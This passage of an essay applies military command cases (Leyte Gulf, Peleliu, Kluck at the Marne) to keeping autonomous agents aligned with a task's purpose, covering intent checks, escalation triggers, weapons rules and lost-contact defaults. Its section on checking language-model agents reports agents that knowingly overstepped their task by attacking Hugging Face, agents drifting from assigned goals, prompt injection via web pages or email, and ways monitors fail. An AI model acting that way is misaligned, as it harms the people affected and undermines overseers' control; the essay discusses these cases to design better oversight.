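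Kurita met a group of six small escort carriers and seven lighter warships off the island of Samar. Their crews fought back so fiercely that he broke off the attack after more than two hours and never reached the transports. The group lost two carriers, one of them to a suicide aircraft, and three other ships that day, and more than 1,000 Americans died. Halsey's aircraft sank three of the four Japanese carriers and crippled the fourth, which American cruisers then sank. Halsey's battleships turned south in response to calls for help and a message from Nimitz, so they missed the fight in the north and arrived too late for the one at the strait.

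Halsey defended his decision for the rest of his life. He argued that carriers were Japan's most dangerous ships, that Kurita's force was too badly damaged to win, and that dividing the fleet would have exposed each part to attack. He called guarding the strait childish. He insisted that his job was to attack, not to protect the Seventh Fleet, and his main regret was turning south.

His order does support this defence, because it put destroying the enemy fleet first. But Kurita's force was also a major part of that fleet. If Halsey had left his battleships at the strait, they could have covered the landing and carried out the primary task at the same time. Samuel Eliot Morison, who wrote a history of the wartime navy with the navy's backing, thought Halsey had enough ships to deal with both enemies. Halsey had ten carriers against four, and six fast battleships against Kurita's remaining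 four. Nimitz wrote privately to King that it had never occurred to him that Halsey would leave the strait unguarded.

The Japanese carriers had also lost most of their value as targets. A carrier is dangerous because of its aircraft, and these four had set out with just over a hundred in total, fewer than two large American carriers would have carried. Japan had lost most of its trained carrier pilots in June and was using the ships as bait. Halsey could not have counted their aircraft from a distance, but sinking carriers now did much less to protect the Philippines than it had when American commanders first made it a priority. That part of the battle resembles persistence, even though Halsey was following the most aggressive reading of his orders.

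### Cases chosen for their failures

People study Peleliu, the Marne and Leyte Gulf because something went wrong there. Suppose commanders receive 100 late recommendations to cancel an operation and go ahead in 80 cases, eight of which end in disaster. Someone who reads only about those eight will think that going ahead usually ends in disaster, although it did so one time in ten. They will also miss any cases in which cancelling would have thrown away a success.

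Between March and September 1944, American commanders in the Pacific dropped planned landings at Hansa Bay, Kavieng, Babelthuap (the largest of the Palaus), Yap and the Talaud Islands, as well as the November landing on Mindanao. They had a habit of revising plans, and Peleliu was an exception. The famous cases leave out cancelled landings like these, which few people outside the field have heard of. The cancellations are not proven successes, though, since nobody knows how the attacks would have gone.

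Cases where commanders were right to keep to an objective are even harder to find in the records. If holding Peleliu prevented an air attack on MacArthur's ships, there would be no evidence of it. If Nimitz had cancelled the landing and Japanese aircraft had then used the island to bomb the Leyte convoys, historians might now criticise him for giving up a sound plan because of two days of raids. Such judgements can also change. Many officers thought Spruance was too cautious when he stayed near Saipan in June, but his decision looked wiser after Halsey made the opposite choice in October.

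Hindsight also makes it easier to tell good information from bad. Halsey's advice on Peleliu looks perceptive now, but that day he also passed on a report from islanders that there were no Japanese on Leyte. MacArthur's headquarters replied that most of its agents contradicted this, and the agents were right. Leyte took more than two months to capture, and about 3,500 American soldiers died there. Nimitz had to judge both the advice and the report before anyone knew which was sound. Our view of Kluck also depends on how things turned out. In August 1870 a Prussian general, Constantin von Alvensleben, attacked what he took to be a French rearguard near Metz and found himself fighting most of an army. His corps held on and blocked the French retreat, so soldiers remember him for his initiative. If the French had been as weak at Paris as Kluck believed, they might remember him the same way.

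The four cases are not independent. Three took place in the Pacific within eight months, and Halsey took part in all three. Each time, he favoured seizing an unexpected opportunity. This served the purpose well at Emirau and arguably would have done so at Peleliu, but it left the strait open at Leyte Gulf.

These cases show that senior commanders can continue with an objective even when they know its purpose and the latest news, as Nimitz did. They also show that a subordinate can harm a purpose by acting on a sincere reading of it, as Kluck did. They don't show how often either happens. To find out, a historian would need to collect every recorded proposal to change an objective in a whole campaign, including those that commanders accepted. Officers who did not know the outcomes could then judge each proposal from the dispatches available when it was made.

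## Checking whether a task still serves its purpose

Nimitz reconsidered the Peleliu landing because Halsey sent a dispatch recommending that he cancel it, but the vehicles at the bridge received no such message. An *intent check* is a test, made during execution, of whether the current subgoal still serves the higher purpose. An agent can run one routinely, without waiting for someone to raise a doubt, but only if it received and understood the purpose along with the task before the operation began.

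### Sending the purpose with the task

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Army Doctrine Publication Land Operations*, withdrawn in 2022, defines a mission as a task together with its purpose, much as the U.S. Marine Corps does. In that form, the order to the vehicles would read "hold the bridge until 06:00 so that the relief column can cross there". The vehicles can tell from the word "there" that the task depends on the column's route.

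An article by Angus Fletcher and Tom Gaines, from West Point's Modern War Institute, limits intent to one critical action and one reason. Their example is an order to take a hill so as to cover a unit below it. A leader who finds a better hill can use that one, and a leader who sees that the unit has moved on does not need to take any hill. The second leader's intent check succeeds easily because the unit is in plain view, whereas the vehicles cannot see the column.

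US Army doctrine requires subordinates two levels down to understand a commander's intent, so orders include the intent of the two levels above. The vehicles' orders would then include both their commander's aim of getting the column across the river and the general's aim of relieving the town. Suppose the vehicles receive a radio report that the town has surrendered. The column can still cross, so they need the general's intent to determine that crossing no longer serves a purpose.

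In practice, instructions often omit their purpose. *Mission Command* (Stewart, 2009) reviews Gary Klein's analysis of 35 intent statements from US Army exercises. Only eight gave any higher-level goal, while details of the plan filled more than a third of the text. This may be partly because no higher headquarters took part in the exercises. The statements mentioned *anti-goals*, or results to avoid, least often. The anti-goal "Do not block the river road" would have stopped the vehicles from laying mines at 04:00, but the commander would have had to foresee at midnight that someone might need the road.

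A commander who cannot foresee every situation can still state priorities. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) describes a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues. Some intent statements prescribed particular courses of action, and others listed priorities, such as risk and cost, for choosing between them. The statements that listed priorities led to better shared understanding and made people more adaptable.

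### Brief-backs and surprise reports

In a *brief-back*, subordinates explain their plans to the commander, who can correct misunderstandings before the operation starts. Research on conversation, which Holder also reviews, distinguishes repeating a message from showing that one has understood it, for instance by rephrasing it. A language model can easily repeat an order word for word, so a plan with a reason for each step is better evidence that it has understood.

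A brief-back does not guarantee that subordinates will respond well to a surprise. The company commanders in Shattuck's exercise had all briefed their orders back, and many of their responses still did not match their commander's intent, though they might have done worse without the brief-back.

The protection is limited partly because subordinates usually explain what they will do if events go as expected. At midnight the vehicles could have described a sound plan, even one that included mining the river road, and the commander would have had no reason to object. Asking what they would do if the column took another route would have revealed that they had no way to learn of the change. The commander could then have given them a direct link to the column, which is much easier to arrange at midnight than at 03:00.

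Units can practice answering such questions with Shattuck's training method, which follows the same steps as his exercise but is run by the unit itself. The executive officer, the unit's second-in-command, writes three to five surprise reports in which the assigned mission no longer fits the situation but the commander's intent still holds. The commander and the subordinates separately record their responses, then watch the recordings together.

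The executive officer looks for differences in reasoning as well as in the final decision because, as in the original exercise, two officers may agree only by coincidence or mean different things by the same term.

A report that the column had turned to the ford would fit this method well, because the vehicles' mission would no longer serve its purpose but the commander would still want the column across. A report that the town had surrendered would not fit, because the commander's intent would no longer apply either. Units that train only on Shattuck's reports therefore practise finding another way to serve a purpose, but not abandoning one that no longer applies.

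### Has the situation changed?

Once an operation has begun, British mission analysis provides a question for checking the task. Mission analysis is the part of planning in which commanders work out what their superior wants, what tasks follow from it and what limits they must respect. It ends by asking whether the situation has changed and whether the commander needs to take another decision. Commanders can repeat the question at any time, and each answer permits something different:

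- If nothing has changed, they carry on.
- If the situation has changed but the plan is still valid, they also carry on.
- If the mission is still feasible but the plan no longer fits, they amend the plan.
- If the mission is no longer valid, they consult their superior. If they cannot, they act on their own initiative to support the superior's main effort, meaning the action that the superior considers most important, and stay within the superior's intent.

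A subordinate who gives the third answer may replan locally, and one who gives the fourth may set aside the task itself. It is easy to choose the wrong answer, because a mission can be feasible without being valid. At 04:00 the vehicles can still hold the bridge if they save ammunition. If they start with feasibility, they will amend their plan and mine the river road. They should first check whether anyone still needs the bridge, and consider how to hold it only if someone does.

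The timing of the question also matters. *The Three Step Estimate* (Arthur, 2014) puts it at the end of mission analysis, before the commander looks for options. The commander asks whether anything has changed since the superior gave the orders and, if so, considers the consequences. This catches changes that occur while orders travel down the chain of command. The vehicles would have passed this check at midnight, so they would have needed to repeat it later.

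Fletcher and Gaines suggest a different prompt for leaders who have lost contact with their commander. A leader who feels alarmed should vividly remember succeeding in a similar situation. If the leader's pulse then slows, the alarm was false and the leader should keep to the objective. If it stays high, the leader should review the plan in light of its purpose. This may prevent needless changes made in panic, but it would not help at the bridge, because nothing alarming happens there at 03:00. A fixed schedule would at least make the vehicles check whether their task still serves its purpose.

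APM's *Understanding your project mission*, which adapts the method for project managers, words the question differently: "How might the picture change and how might it affect me?" This version is useful for machines because planners can answer it in advance, and a designer can turn the answers into a list of things to watch.

### The bridge as a worked check

For the vehicles, the list would begin with the subgoal (holding the bridge until 06:00) and the purpose (getting the column across so that it can relieve the town), followed by the assumptions that connect them. Each assumption needs an observation that would show it to be false and a response to that observation.

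| Assumption | Observation that would show it is false | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The column has not crossed yet | The column reaches the far bank | Report and ask for new work |
| The town still needs relief, and relief is possible | News that the town has surrendered | Ask whether the column needs cover to turn back |
| The column will cross by this bridge | A new route, or an empty main road at 05:00 | Locate the column and offer to cover its crossing |
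| Holding the bridge does not endanger the column | Enemy patrols move towards the column | Break off at once, then report |

These assumptions correspond, in order, to the four ways a subgoal can stop serving its purpose. Suppose the vehicles have this list but receive no news. If the column crosses the bridge early, they see it and can stop. If the town surrenders or the column turns to the ford, they notice only at 05:00, when the road is still empty, and they can't tell which has happened. If their gunfire sends patrols upstream, they may see the patrols leave but not know that the column is upstream. They might even take the patrols' departure as a sign of success.

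The list therefore catches one of the four cases promptly, two late, and the last not at all. Running through it every minute would not help. The robot in the altered maze had the same problem. It could interrupt its route, but it gained nothing from this because it still relied on old values.

The vehicles would do better if each assumption expired unless confirmed. Suppose the column's navigation system automatically sends its planned route every 15 minutes. The vehicles would receive information about the ford by 03:15, even though the commander forgot to tell them. If no message arrived by then, they would mark the third assumption as unknown, which would signal that they needed to find out where the column was. This arrangement fails if the navigation system has the wrong route, for instance because the driver left the planned route without updating it.

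Rationale-based monitors could create part of this list automatically if the commander sent the reasons for the plan along with the order.

A change of method needs its own check. Before laying mines at 04:00, the vehicles should identify what must be true for this to be harmless. One condition is that no friendly force needs the river road. If their last news of the column's route came at midnight, it is four hours old, and they must request an update before going ahead. This check can prevent substitution even when the original list contains nothing about mines.

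### What a robot needs to know

Holder wrote the 2017 report for the US Army Research Laboratory to clarify what it would mean for a robot to follow a soldier's intent. It sorts the behaviour of such robots into seven types, mostly in order of how much the robot must work out for itself:

1. It follows a basic command, such as carrying an object between two points.
2. It interprets ambiguous references, such as "behind the car".
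3. It meets a condition, such as staying hidden.
4. It works out its own tasks from a broader assignment.
5. It adapts when the situation changes.
6. It takes information and instructions from several people.
7. It works towards a desired result for long periods without regular human input.

According to Holder, only the fourth and later types test whether a robot understands intent, because in the earlier ones it is told exactly what to do. A robot of the third type could hold the bridge and stay hidden all night without needing to know about the column.

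Intent checks belong to the fifth type. The robot must recognise when a change calls for adaptation, and Holder lists what it would need to know to do so: the order of priority among tasks, the stages of the mission and the signs that each has begun, the planned result, and the important features of the battlefield. One sign of such a change is that something is not where it should be under the plan, such as hostages missing from a building. The empty road at 05:00 is another. The robot could then send its superiors information that might lead them to change or cancel the mission.

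The same type includes robots that leave an assigned task for a more urgent one, such as recovering a casualty. A commander may want this, but the robot's choice depends on a list of priorities that someone wrote earlier. If the list ranks saving ammunition too high, the robot may adapt in a harmful way. Holder also notes that a robot may ask for clarification, but only if it recognises that it needs to.

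The framework is a guide for developers, based on published research and input from soldiers. It sets out what an intent check requires, but Holder did not test it on robots, so it cannot show how well a robot would carry one out.

### Checking language-model agents while they work

One common way to check a language-model agent is to have a second model compare the user's request with the agent's proposed next step and block the step if they do not match. LlamaFirewall, which Meta released in 2025, includes a checker that examines an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent has strayed from the user's objective. This checker's main use is to catch agents that have followed malicious instructions hidden in a web page or an email.

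This arrangement is better at catching agents that exceed their orders than agents that keep following an order after it has stopped serving its purpose. If the vehicles propose to stay in position at 05:00, the step matches their order, so a checker given only the order will approve it.

A checker can need more than the agent's higher purpose. In a simulation by Arike and colleagues, an agent managing an investment fund had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion and then minimise emissions. To judge a purchase, a checker would need both goals, the $5 billion threshold and the current size of the fund. If it had only the lasting goal of low emissions, it would object to most of the purchases the agent was supposed to make in the first phase, and if it had only the profit goal, it would still approve those purchases in the second.

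A checker that examines only proposed steps would also miss much of the drift in that experiment, because the agents drifted more by keeping old stocks than by buying new ones, and keeping a stock requires no step. The checker would have to review the whole portfolio at intervals, and the vehicles' position at the bridge even when they proposed nothing new.

Asking the agent whether it is still pursuing its goal is an even weaker check, since some of the investment agents could restate their goals correctly and drifted anyway. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also knew that they had left their assigned task, so reminding them of it would have told them nothing new. An independent checker able to block their actions could have stopped them.

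Judging any such checker requires two figures: its *catch rate*, the share of harmful steps that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of acceptable steps that it flags. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 steps, of which 10 would defeat the purpose. A checker with a catch rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent flags 9 harmful steps and about 50 acceptable ones. Only about 15 per cent of the flagged steps are harmful, so a busy supervisor may start to approve flagged steps without looking.

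The investment simulation would be a good place to measure both figures, because the experimenters know exactly when the right behaviour changes. An alarm about a profitable purchase would be false before the switch and genuine after it.

The false-alarm rate also depends on what counts as acceptable. Stewart contrasts commanders who use intent to lead subordinates to one expected solution with those who use it to set a boundary around several. He suggests that Shattuck's exercise leaned towards the first approach, since some responses counted as mismatches may still have been within the commander's intent. A checker built on the first approach would stop the leader who had found a better hill, while one built on the second would let the leader proceed but would require its designer to describe the boundary.

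### When the purpose is a poor guide

An intent check is limited by how specifically the task's purpose is stated. If the vehicles' order had ended with "in order to support the offensive", nothing the vehicles observed could have shown that the bridge no longer mattered. A writer can test a statement of purpose by trying to name an event that would make the task pointless, and if none comes to mind, the purpose is too vague for a check.

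A clear purpose can also go out of date. In work from 2003 that Holder describes, Neely proposed splitting intent into two parts for forces connected by computer networks. A long-term statement would cover the whole operation, and commanders would post shorter-term intent on a shared display and update it as events developed. The vehicles could then have seen a new entry about the ford, but only if the commander had posted one. A unit cut off from the network would have only the long-term statement.

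Some commanders fear that agents allowed to judge a task's purpose will use that purpose to excuse disobedience. The Prussian army accepted this risk. Stewart retells the story of a major who defended a tactical mistake by saying he had followed orders. Prince Frederick Charles replied that the king had made him a major because he "would know when not to obey".

One safeguard is to require agents to name the assumption that has failed and the observation that shows it. This would expose an agent that simply preferred a different mission, but it would not have stopped Kluck, who could truthfully have reported that he was too far ahead to fall in behind the Second Army. He mistakenly dropped the whole task when only part of it had become impractical, even though the German flank still needed a guard. An agent should therefore keep every part of a task whose reasons still hold, even when an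 assumption about another part has failed.

A second checker may share the first agent's mistake. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors and the checker normally misses 10 per cent of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the cause of the error, 10 get through. But if 40 of the errors come from an outdated report that the checker also relies on, it misses all 40, plus 6 of the other 60, so 46 get through.

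Better reasoning would not correct those 40, because the checker relies on the same false report. Kinkaid and Nimitz made the same mistake about Task Force 34 at Leyte Gulf, and their agreement added no evidence because both relied on one ambiguous message. The three vehicles at the bridge could check one another repeatedly, and each check would return the same answer, that the column was coming. A simple program that received the column's position would be a better checker than a fourth vehicle with only the same information as the other three.

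## When an agent should stop and ask

The vehicles at the bridge cannot find the column by checking one another's reasoning, but they can radio a commander who knows where it is. An *escalation trigger* is a condition under which an agent must stop, report or ask for new instructions. The commander has to set it in advance because an agent that drifts usually sees nothing wrong and so has no reason to call.

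### What can set off a trigger

A trigger can depend on an assumption behind the task. For example, the vehicles might have orders to call if the main road is still empty at 05:00. Only this type of trigger directly tests whether the subgoal still serves the purpose, so it can catch an agent persisting with a subgoal that no longer does, even when the agent's own work is going perfectly. But it covers only assumptions that someone wrote down and that the agent can observe, and signs that an assumption has failed may appear late, as they do here.

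An agent needs only a clock or a map to apply a limit on time or area. These limits work even if nobody foresaw what would go wrong, because the agent has to call whenever it reaches one, but they detect nothing before then. The order to hold the bridge until 06:00 already has a time limit, and the vehicles can do all the harm in the example before 06:00. An hourly limit would catch the problem sooner, but it would also require five calls from every unit between midnight and 06:00, most of them about tasks that were still sound.

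The agent can also measure how far its plan has moved from the one the commander approved. In Tewari's baseline, the repair at 04:00 changes a plan of 30 actions by 2.25 units, so a trigger set at 6 units would not fire. Three repairs of that size to different parts of the plan would add up to 6.75 units and fire it, but only if the vehicles compare each version with the original rather than the previous version. This type of trigger is therefore best at catching substitution that builds up gradually. It misses persistence, because an agent that persists may not change its plan at all, and it misses small changes with serious consequences.

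Laying mines is a small change of that sort, but it is also a new kind of action. A rule requiring the vehicles to call before using any method for the first time that night would stop them at 04:00, before they did any damage. It would not stop a familiar action whose effects have changed, such as firing from the bridge when the noise might send patrols towards the ford. The rule also depends on how someone has sorted the actions. If "defending the bridge" is a single category, it includes mining the road, so the vehicles would not have to call.

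The last type is loss of contact. It would not help at the bridge, because the radio works all night and the commander doesn't call. The vehicles could treat silence on a working radio as a warning only if they were expecting a message.

In the original example, the earliest useful call comes at 04:00, and only because the vehicles ran low on ammunition and considered using mines. With plenty of ammunition, they would have had no reason to call until they detected the empty road at 05:00.

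### What an answer is worth

Calls take time and attention, so a trigger can also be too sensitive. The payoffs at the bridge give a rough idea of when a call is worthwhile. Tewari does not model asking, so the calculation below extends the paper's example and is not one of its results.

At 04:00, repairing the plan is worth 36.7 if the column still needs the bridge and 6.7 if it does not. Stopping is worth 20 in both cases. Let q be the probability that the purpose has lapsed, and suppose that asking costs 1 and brings a correct answer. The vehicles then repair the plan if the column is coming and stop if it is not. The expected payoffs are:

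Carry on: 36.7 − 30q

Stop: 20

Ask: 36.7 × (1 − q) + 20q − 1 = 35.7 − 16.7q

Asking is better than carrying on when 13.3q > 1, so when q is above about 7.5 per cent. It is better than stopping when 16.7 × (1 − q) > 1, so when q is below about 94 per cent. Outside this range, the answer would change the decision too rarely to justify the call. At a q of 2 per cent, for example, 98 calls in 100 would end with the vehicles doing what they were already about to do.

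The range is wide because a call does little harm compared with either mistake. The range shrinks quickly if the vehicles have to wait for the answer. Suppose each minute of waiting adds 0.2 to that harm because the enemy is attacking.

| Wait for an answer | Total cost of asking | Asking is best when q is between |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.5% and 94% |
| 6 minutes | 2.2 | 17% and 87% |
| 20 minutes | 5 | 38% and 70% |
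| 30 minutes | 7 | 53% and 58% |

If the wait is longer than 32 minutes, the total cost is above about 7.4 and asking is never the best choice. The vehicles should then carry on if q is below about 56 per cent and stop if it is above.

The vehicles can avoid much of the harm of waiting by putting off only the mines and continuing to defend the bridge with their guns. "Ask before laying mines" is therefore a better rule than "stop and ask when ammunition runs low".

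The figure of 6.7 also understates the danger of the mines. It includes the effort wasted on a bridge that nobody needs, but hardly any of the harm to a column driving along a mined road. If that harm lowered the payoff to −50, laying the mines by mistake would be 70 worse than stopping, and asking would be better than carrying on at any q above about 1.4 per cent. A designer who knows that an action could do great harm therefore doesn't need a good estimate of q to require the agent to ask first.

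The estimate matters more for less harmful actions. Suppose that orders like this one lose their purpose without notice at a rate of 2 per cent an hour. At 03:00 q is 5.9 per cent. The plan is still intact and worth 40 or 10, so the vehicles should call only if q is above 10 per cent. By 04:00 q has risen to 7.8 per cent and the shortage of ammunition has lowered the threshold to 7.5 per cent, so they should now call. When a plan breaks, carrying on becomes less valuable, which makes it a good time to ask even if the agent has learned nothing new about the purpose.

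This assumes that whoever answers is better informed than the agent. If the vehicles contacted a staff officer who still had the midnight map, the officer would tell them that the column was on its way, and they would lay the mines with more confidence.

### When everyone asks

How long an agent waits depends on how many others are asking. Suppose that a commander needs three minutes on average to answer a question. In the simplest model of a queue, where questions arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from question to answer is

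3 / (1 − u) minutes

where u is the share of the commander's time that questions take up. With 10 questions an hour, u is 0.5 and an answer takes 6 minutes. With 18 an hour, u is 0.9 and an answer takes 30 minutes, which leaves almost no situation in which asking is worthwhile. At 20 an hour the queue grows without limit.

An agent that considers only how asking affects itself will ask too often, because it ignores the delay to other agents waiting for answers. A vehicle with a minor doubt can delay the answer to another that is about to mine a road. The commander could first answer the questions where a mistake would be most dangerous, or let a deputy answer some of them, as MacArthur's staff did while his ship kept radio silence. Automatic updates on the column's route would also reduce the number of questions.

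Asking too little is also a problem. Some of the travel-planning systems that Yuan and colleagues tested often failed to report that no valid trip existed. A few of Shattuck's company commanders had the opposite fault and would not act without more information. Neither study controlled how often the participants asked, so neither shows what rate is best.

Agents that work in a group also need to know which of them should call the commander. Otherwise, each of the three vehicles could reasonably assume that another had already called. Making one vehicle responsible for calls prevents this and means the commander answers each question only once.

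### A limit for autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, sets a rule for when a weapon must stop or ask its operator. The rule covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, and some that are less autonomous. A weapon must complete its engagements within a period and an area "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and respect other relevant constraints. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. For most autonomous weapons, senior officials must confirm that the design meets this requirement before formal development begins.

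The older version of the Department of Defense directive limited only time. In a 2023 commentary for the think tank CNAS, Paul Scharre points out that the 2023 version added the limit on area and allowed for other limits. He also notes that the standard of proof is now softer. Testing previously had to "ensure" that weapons behave as required, but now it must "provide sufficient confidence" that they do.

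A weapon can follow this rule and still drift, because the rule governs each engagement but not the task the engagements serve. At 05:00 the vehicles are firing at enemy soldiers beside the bridge, an hour before their deadline and inside their area. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The commander did intend to target these soldiers, so the mistake at the bridge is in the task.

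The vehicles can act only on intentions that someone has turned into limits. They could therefore keep fighting at the bridge after the commander has sent the column to the ford, even though the engagement is arguably already inconsistent with the commander's intentions. The directive's wording allows a commander to add the constraint that the vehicles may fight at the bridge only while the column's route crosses it. They would then have to break off or ask once they learned of the new route, but they would still need a way to learn of it.

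The directive does not apply to mines, so its limits would cover the vehicles' guns but not the mines on the river road. The directive also requires a new senior review when a weapon's intended missions, surroundings or targets differ substantially from those already approved. This protects against using a weapon for an untested job, but the vehicles are doing exactly the job they were built to do.

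The rule may soon change. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered a new version by 3 September. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the Pentagon must review the directive every year and ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A week after the memorandum, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned the defence secretary in a letter that an update that weakened safeguards or rushed reviews would risk friendly fire and harm to civilians. In late July, Tan (2026) was still calling for updated definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

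Congress may put part of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would codify the existing review process and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, intervene, end its operation and take manual control. These powers would help at the bridge only if an operator realised that the vehicles' task had lapsed. The bill would also create a record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record might show how often weapons drift without causing damage, if people report missions that were executed well but served no purpose as incidents.

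### Fresh permission for a changed task

A senior review under the directive approves a type of weapon for a type of mission. *When One Task Becomes Another* (Soto, 2026) proposes a similar step for AI agents while they work. An agent may keep a legitimate goal but devise workarounds that exceed the authority it received for the original task. Under Soto's proposal, the agent would need new authorisation whenever its task changes materially. The surrounding system would decide whether to grant it, so that the decision is not left to an agent that is trying to finish the task.

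Software for this already exists. OpenFGA's *Modeling Task-Based Authorization for Agents*, the documentation of a tool for managing permissions, describes agents that have no permanent permissions and receive access to specific actions only when they need it. Vehicles under such a system might start the night with permission to move and fire, but would have to request permission to lay mines. A program at headquarters would deny the request if it had the column's current route, but would probably approve it if it still had the route from midnight.

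An outside decision helps with agents that knowingly exceed their task, like those that attacked Hugging Face, because the system can refuse. It helps with the vehicles because of the information the system holds.

The proposal depends heavily on what counts as a material change. Vehicles could drive to the river road to observe it, then block it with a fallen tree, then mine it, and each step might look like a minor extension of the last. As with the measure of plan changes, the outside system should compare each request with the original task. The proposal does not cover persistence, because the vehicles that stay at the bridge until 06:00 never change their task. Permissions that expire would cover this case. If permission to hold the bridge ran out at 04:00, the vehicles would have to request it again even though their work had not changed.

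### When nobody can answer

An agent that has lost contact cannot ask, so the commander must decide beforehand what it should do. Directive 3000.09 lists degraded communications and jamming among the possible causes of failure, but it does not prescribe a general response to lost contact. Its rule on limits still applies. An isolated weapon may continue an engagement until it reaches a limit, and must then end it because it cannot get its operator's input.

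The table compares four possible defaults for vehicles that lose their radio link at 03:00, before anyone can tell them about the ford.

| Default | If the column is still coming to the bridge | If the column has turned to the ford |
|---|---|---|
| Continue, with freedom to change methods | The bridge has its strongest defence | The vehicles stay, and may mine the column's road |
| Hold, with no new kinds of action | The bridge stays open while ammunition lasts | The column has no cover, but its road stays clear |
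| Withdraw at once | The column reaches an undefended bridge | The vehicles are free, but don't know where to go |
| Continue until the order expires at 04:00 | The bridge is undefended after 04:00 | The vehicles waste an hour at most |

In the earlier calculation, the vehicles can only carry on or stop if they have no radio, and carrying on is better until q reaches about 56 per cent. With a radio, they should have called when q reached 7.5 per cent. An isolated agent should therefore continue in many situations where a connected one should ask, as long as the worst that continuing could do is waste its effort. Mining the road could do much more harm than that, which is the argument for holding. While holding, the vehicles keep up their ordinary defence but do nothing that could badly hurt someone whose position they do not know.

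Withdrawal makes sense where the agent's presence is the main danger, for instance if its gunfire might lead patrols to the ford. At a bridge that the column still needs, withdrawal would let the enemy clear the bridge without a fight by jamming the radio.

An expiry time has the same weakness, but unlike the other defaults, it prompts the commander to reconsider the order. If the order must be renewed every hour, a commander who forgot the vehicles at 03:00 has to think about them again by 04:00. If the column reaches the ford at 04:30, vehicles released at 04:00 have half an hour to drive five kilometres and cover the crossing. A three-hour order would hold them until 06:00. The benefit disappears if the commander renews every order without checking it.

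Renewals also give silence a meaning. Suppose that the vehicles put q at 10 per cent just before a renewal is due. The commander always sends one if the column still needs the bridge, and 90 per cent of messages get through. If the column has gone elsewhere, the commander sends nothing. After one missing renewal, the probability that the purpose has lapsed is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 53 per cent

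which is just below the 56 per cent at which the vehicles should leave. If a second renewal also fails to arrive, and radio faults strike each message independently, the probability is 92 per cent and they should go.

Jamming changes this calculation because it blocks renewals whether or not the column is coming. Silence then gives no information about the column, so q stays at 10 per cent. The vehicles need a way to tell a broken link from a commander with nothing to renew, such as an automatic test signal every minute. If the signal arrives and the renewal does not, they should suspect that their task has lapsed. If both are missing, they should stay. This also makes jamming less useful to the enemy, since it no longer drives the vehicles away.

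Three vehicles can also look for the answer themselves. Their orders could be to send one vehicle upstream if they lose contact, while the other two defend the bridge. At 30 kilometres an hour it would reach the ford in ten minutes, and it would probably meet the column if the column had turned that way. The bridge would lose a third of its defenders for about twenty minutes. In 1914 Hentsch likewise travelled to Kluck with news that the wireless had failed to deliver, but he arrived after the fighting had begun.

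The column's commander also has to know which default the commander chooses. If the vehicles leave at 04:00 because nobody renewed their order, but the column's commander expects them to stay until 06:00, the column may drive onto a bridge the enemy now holds.
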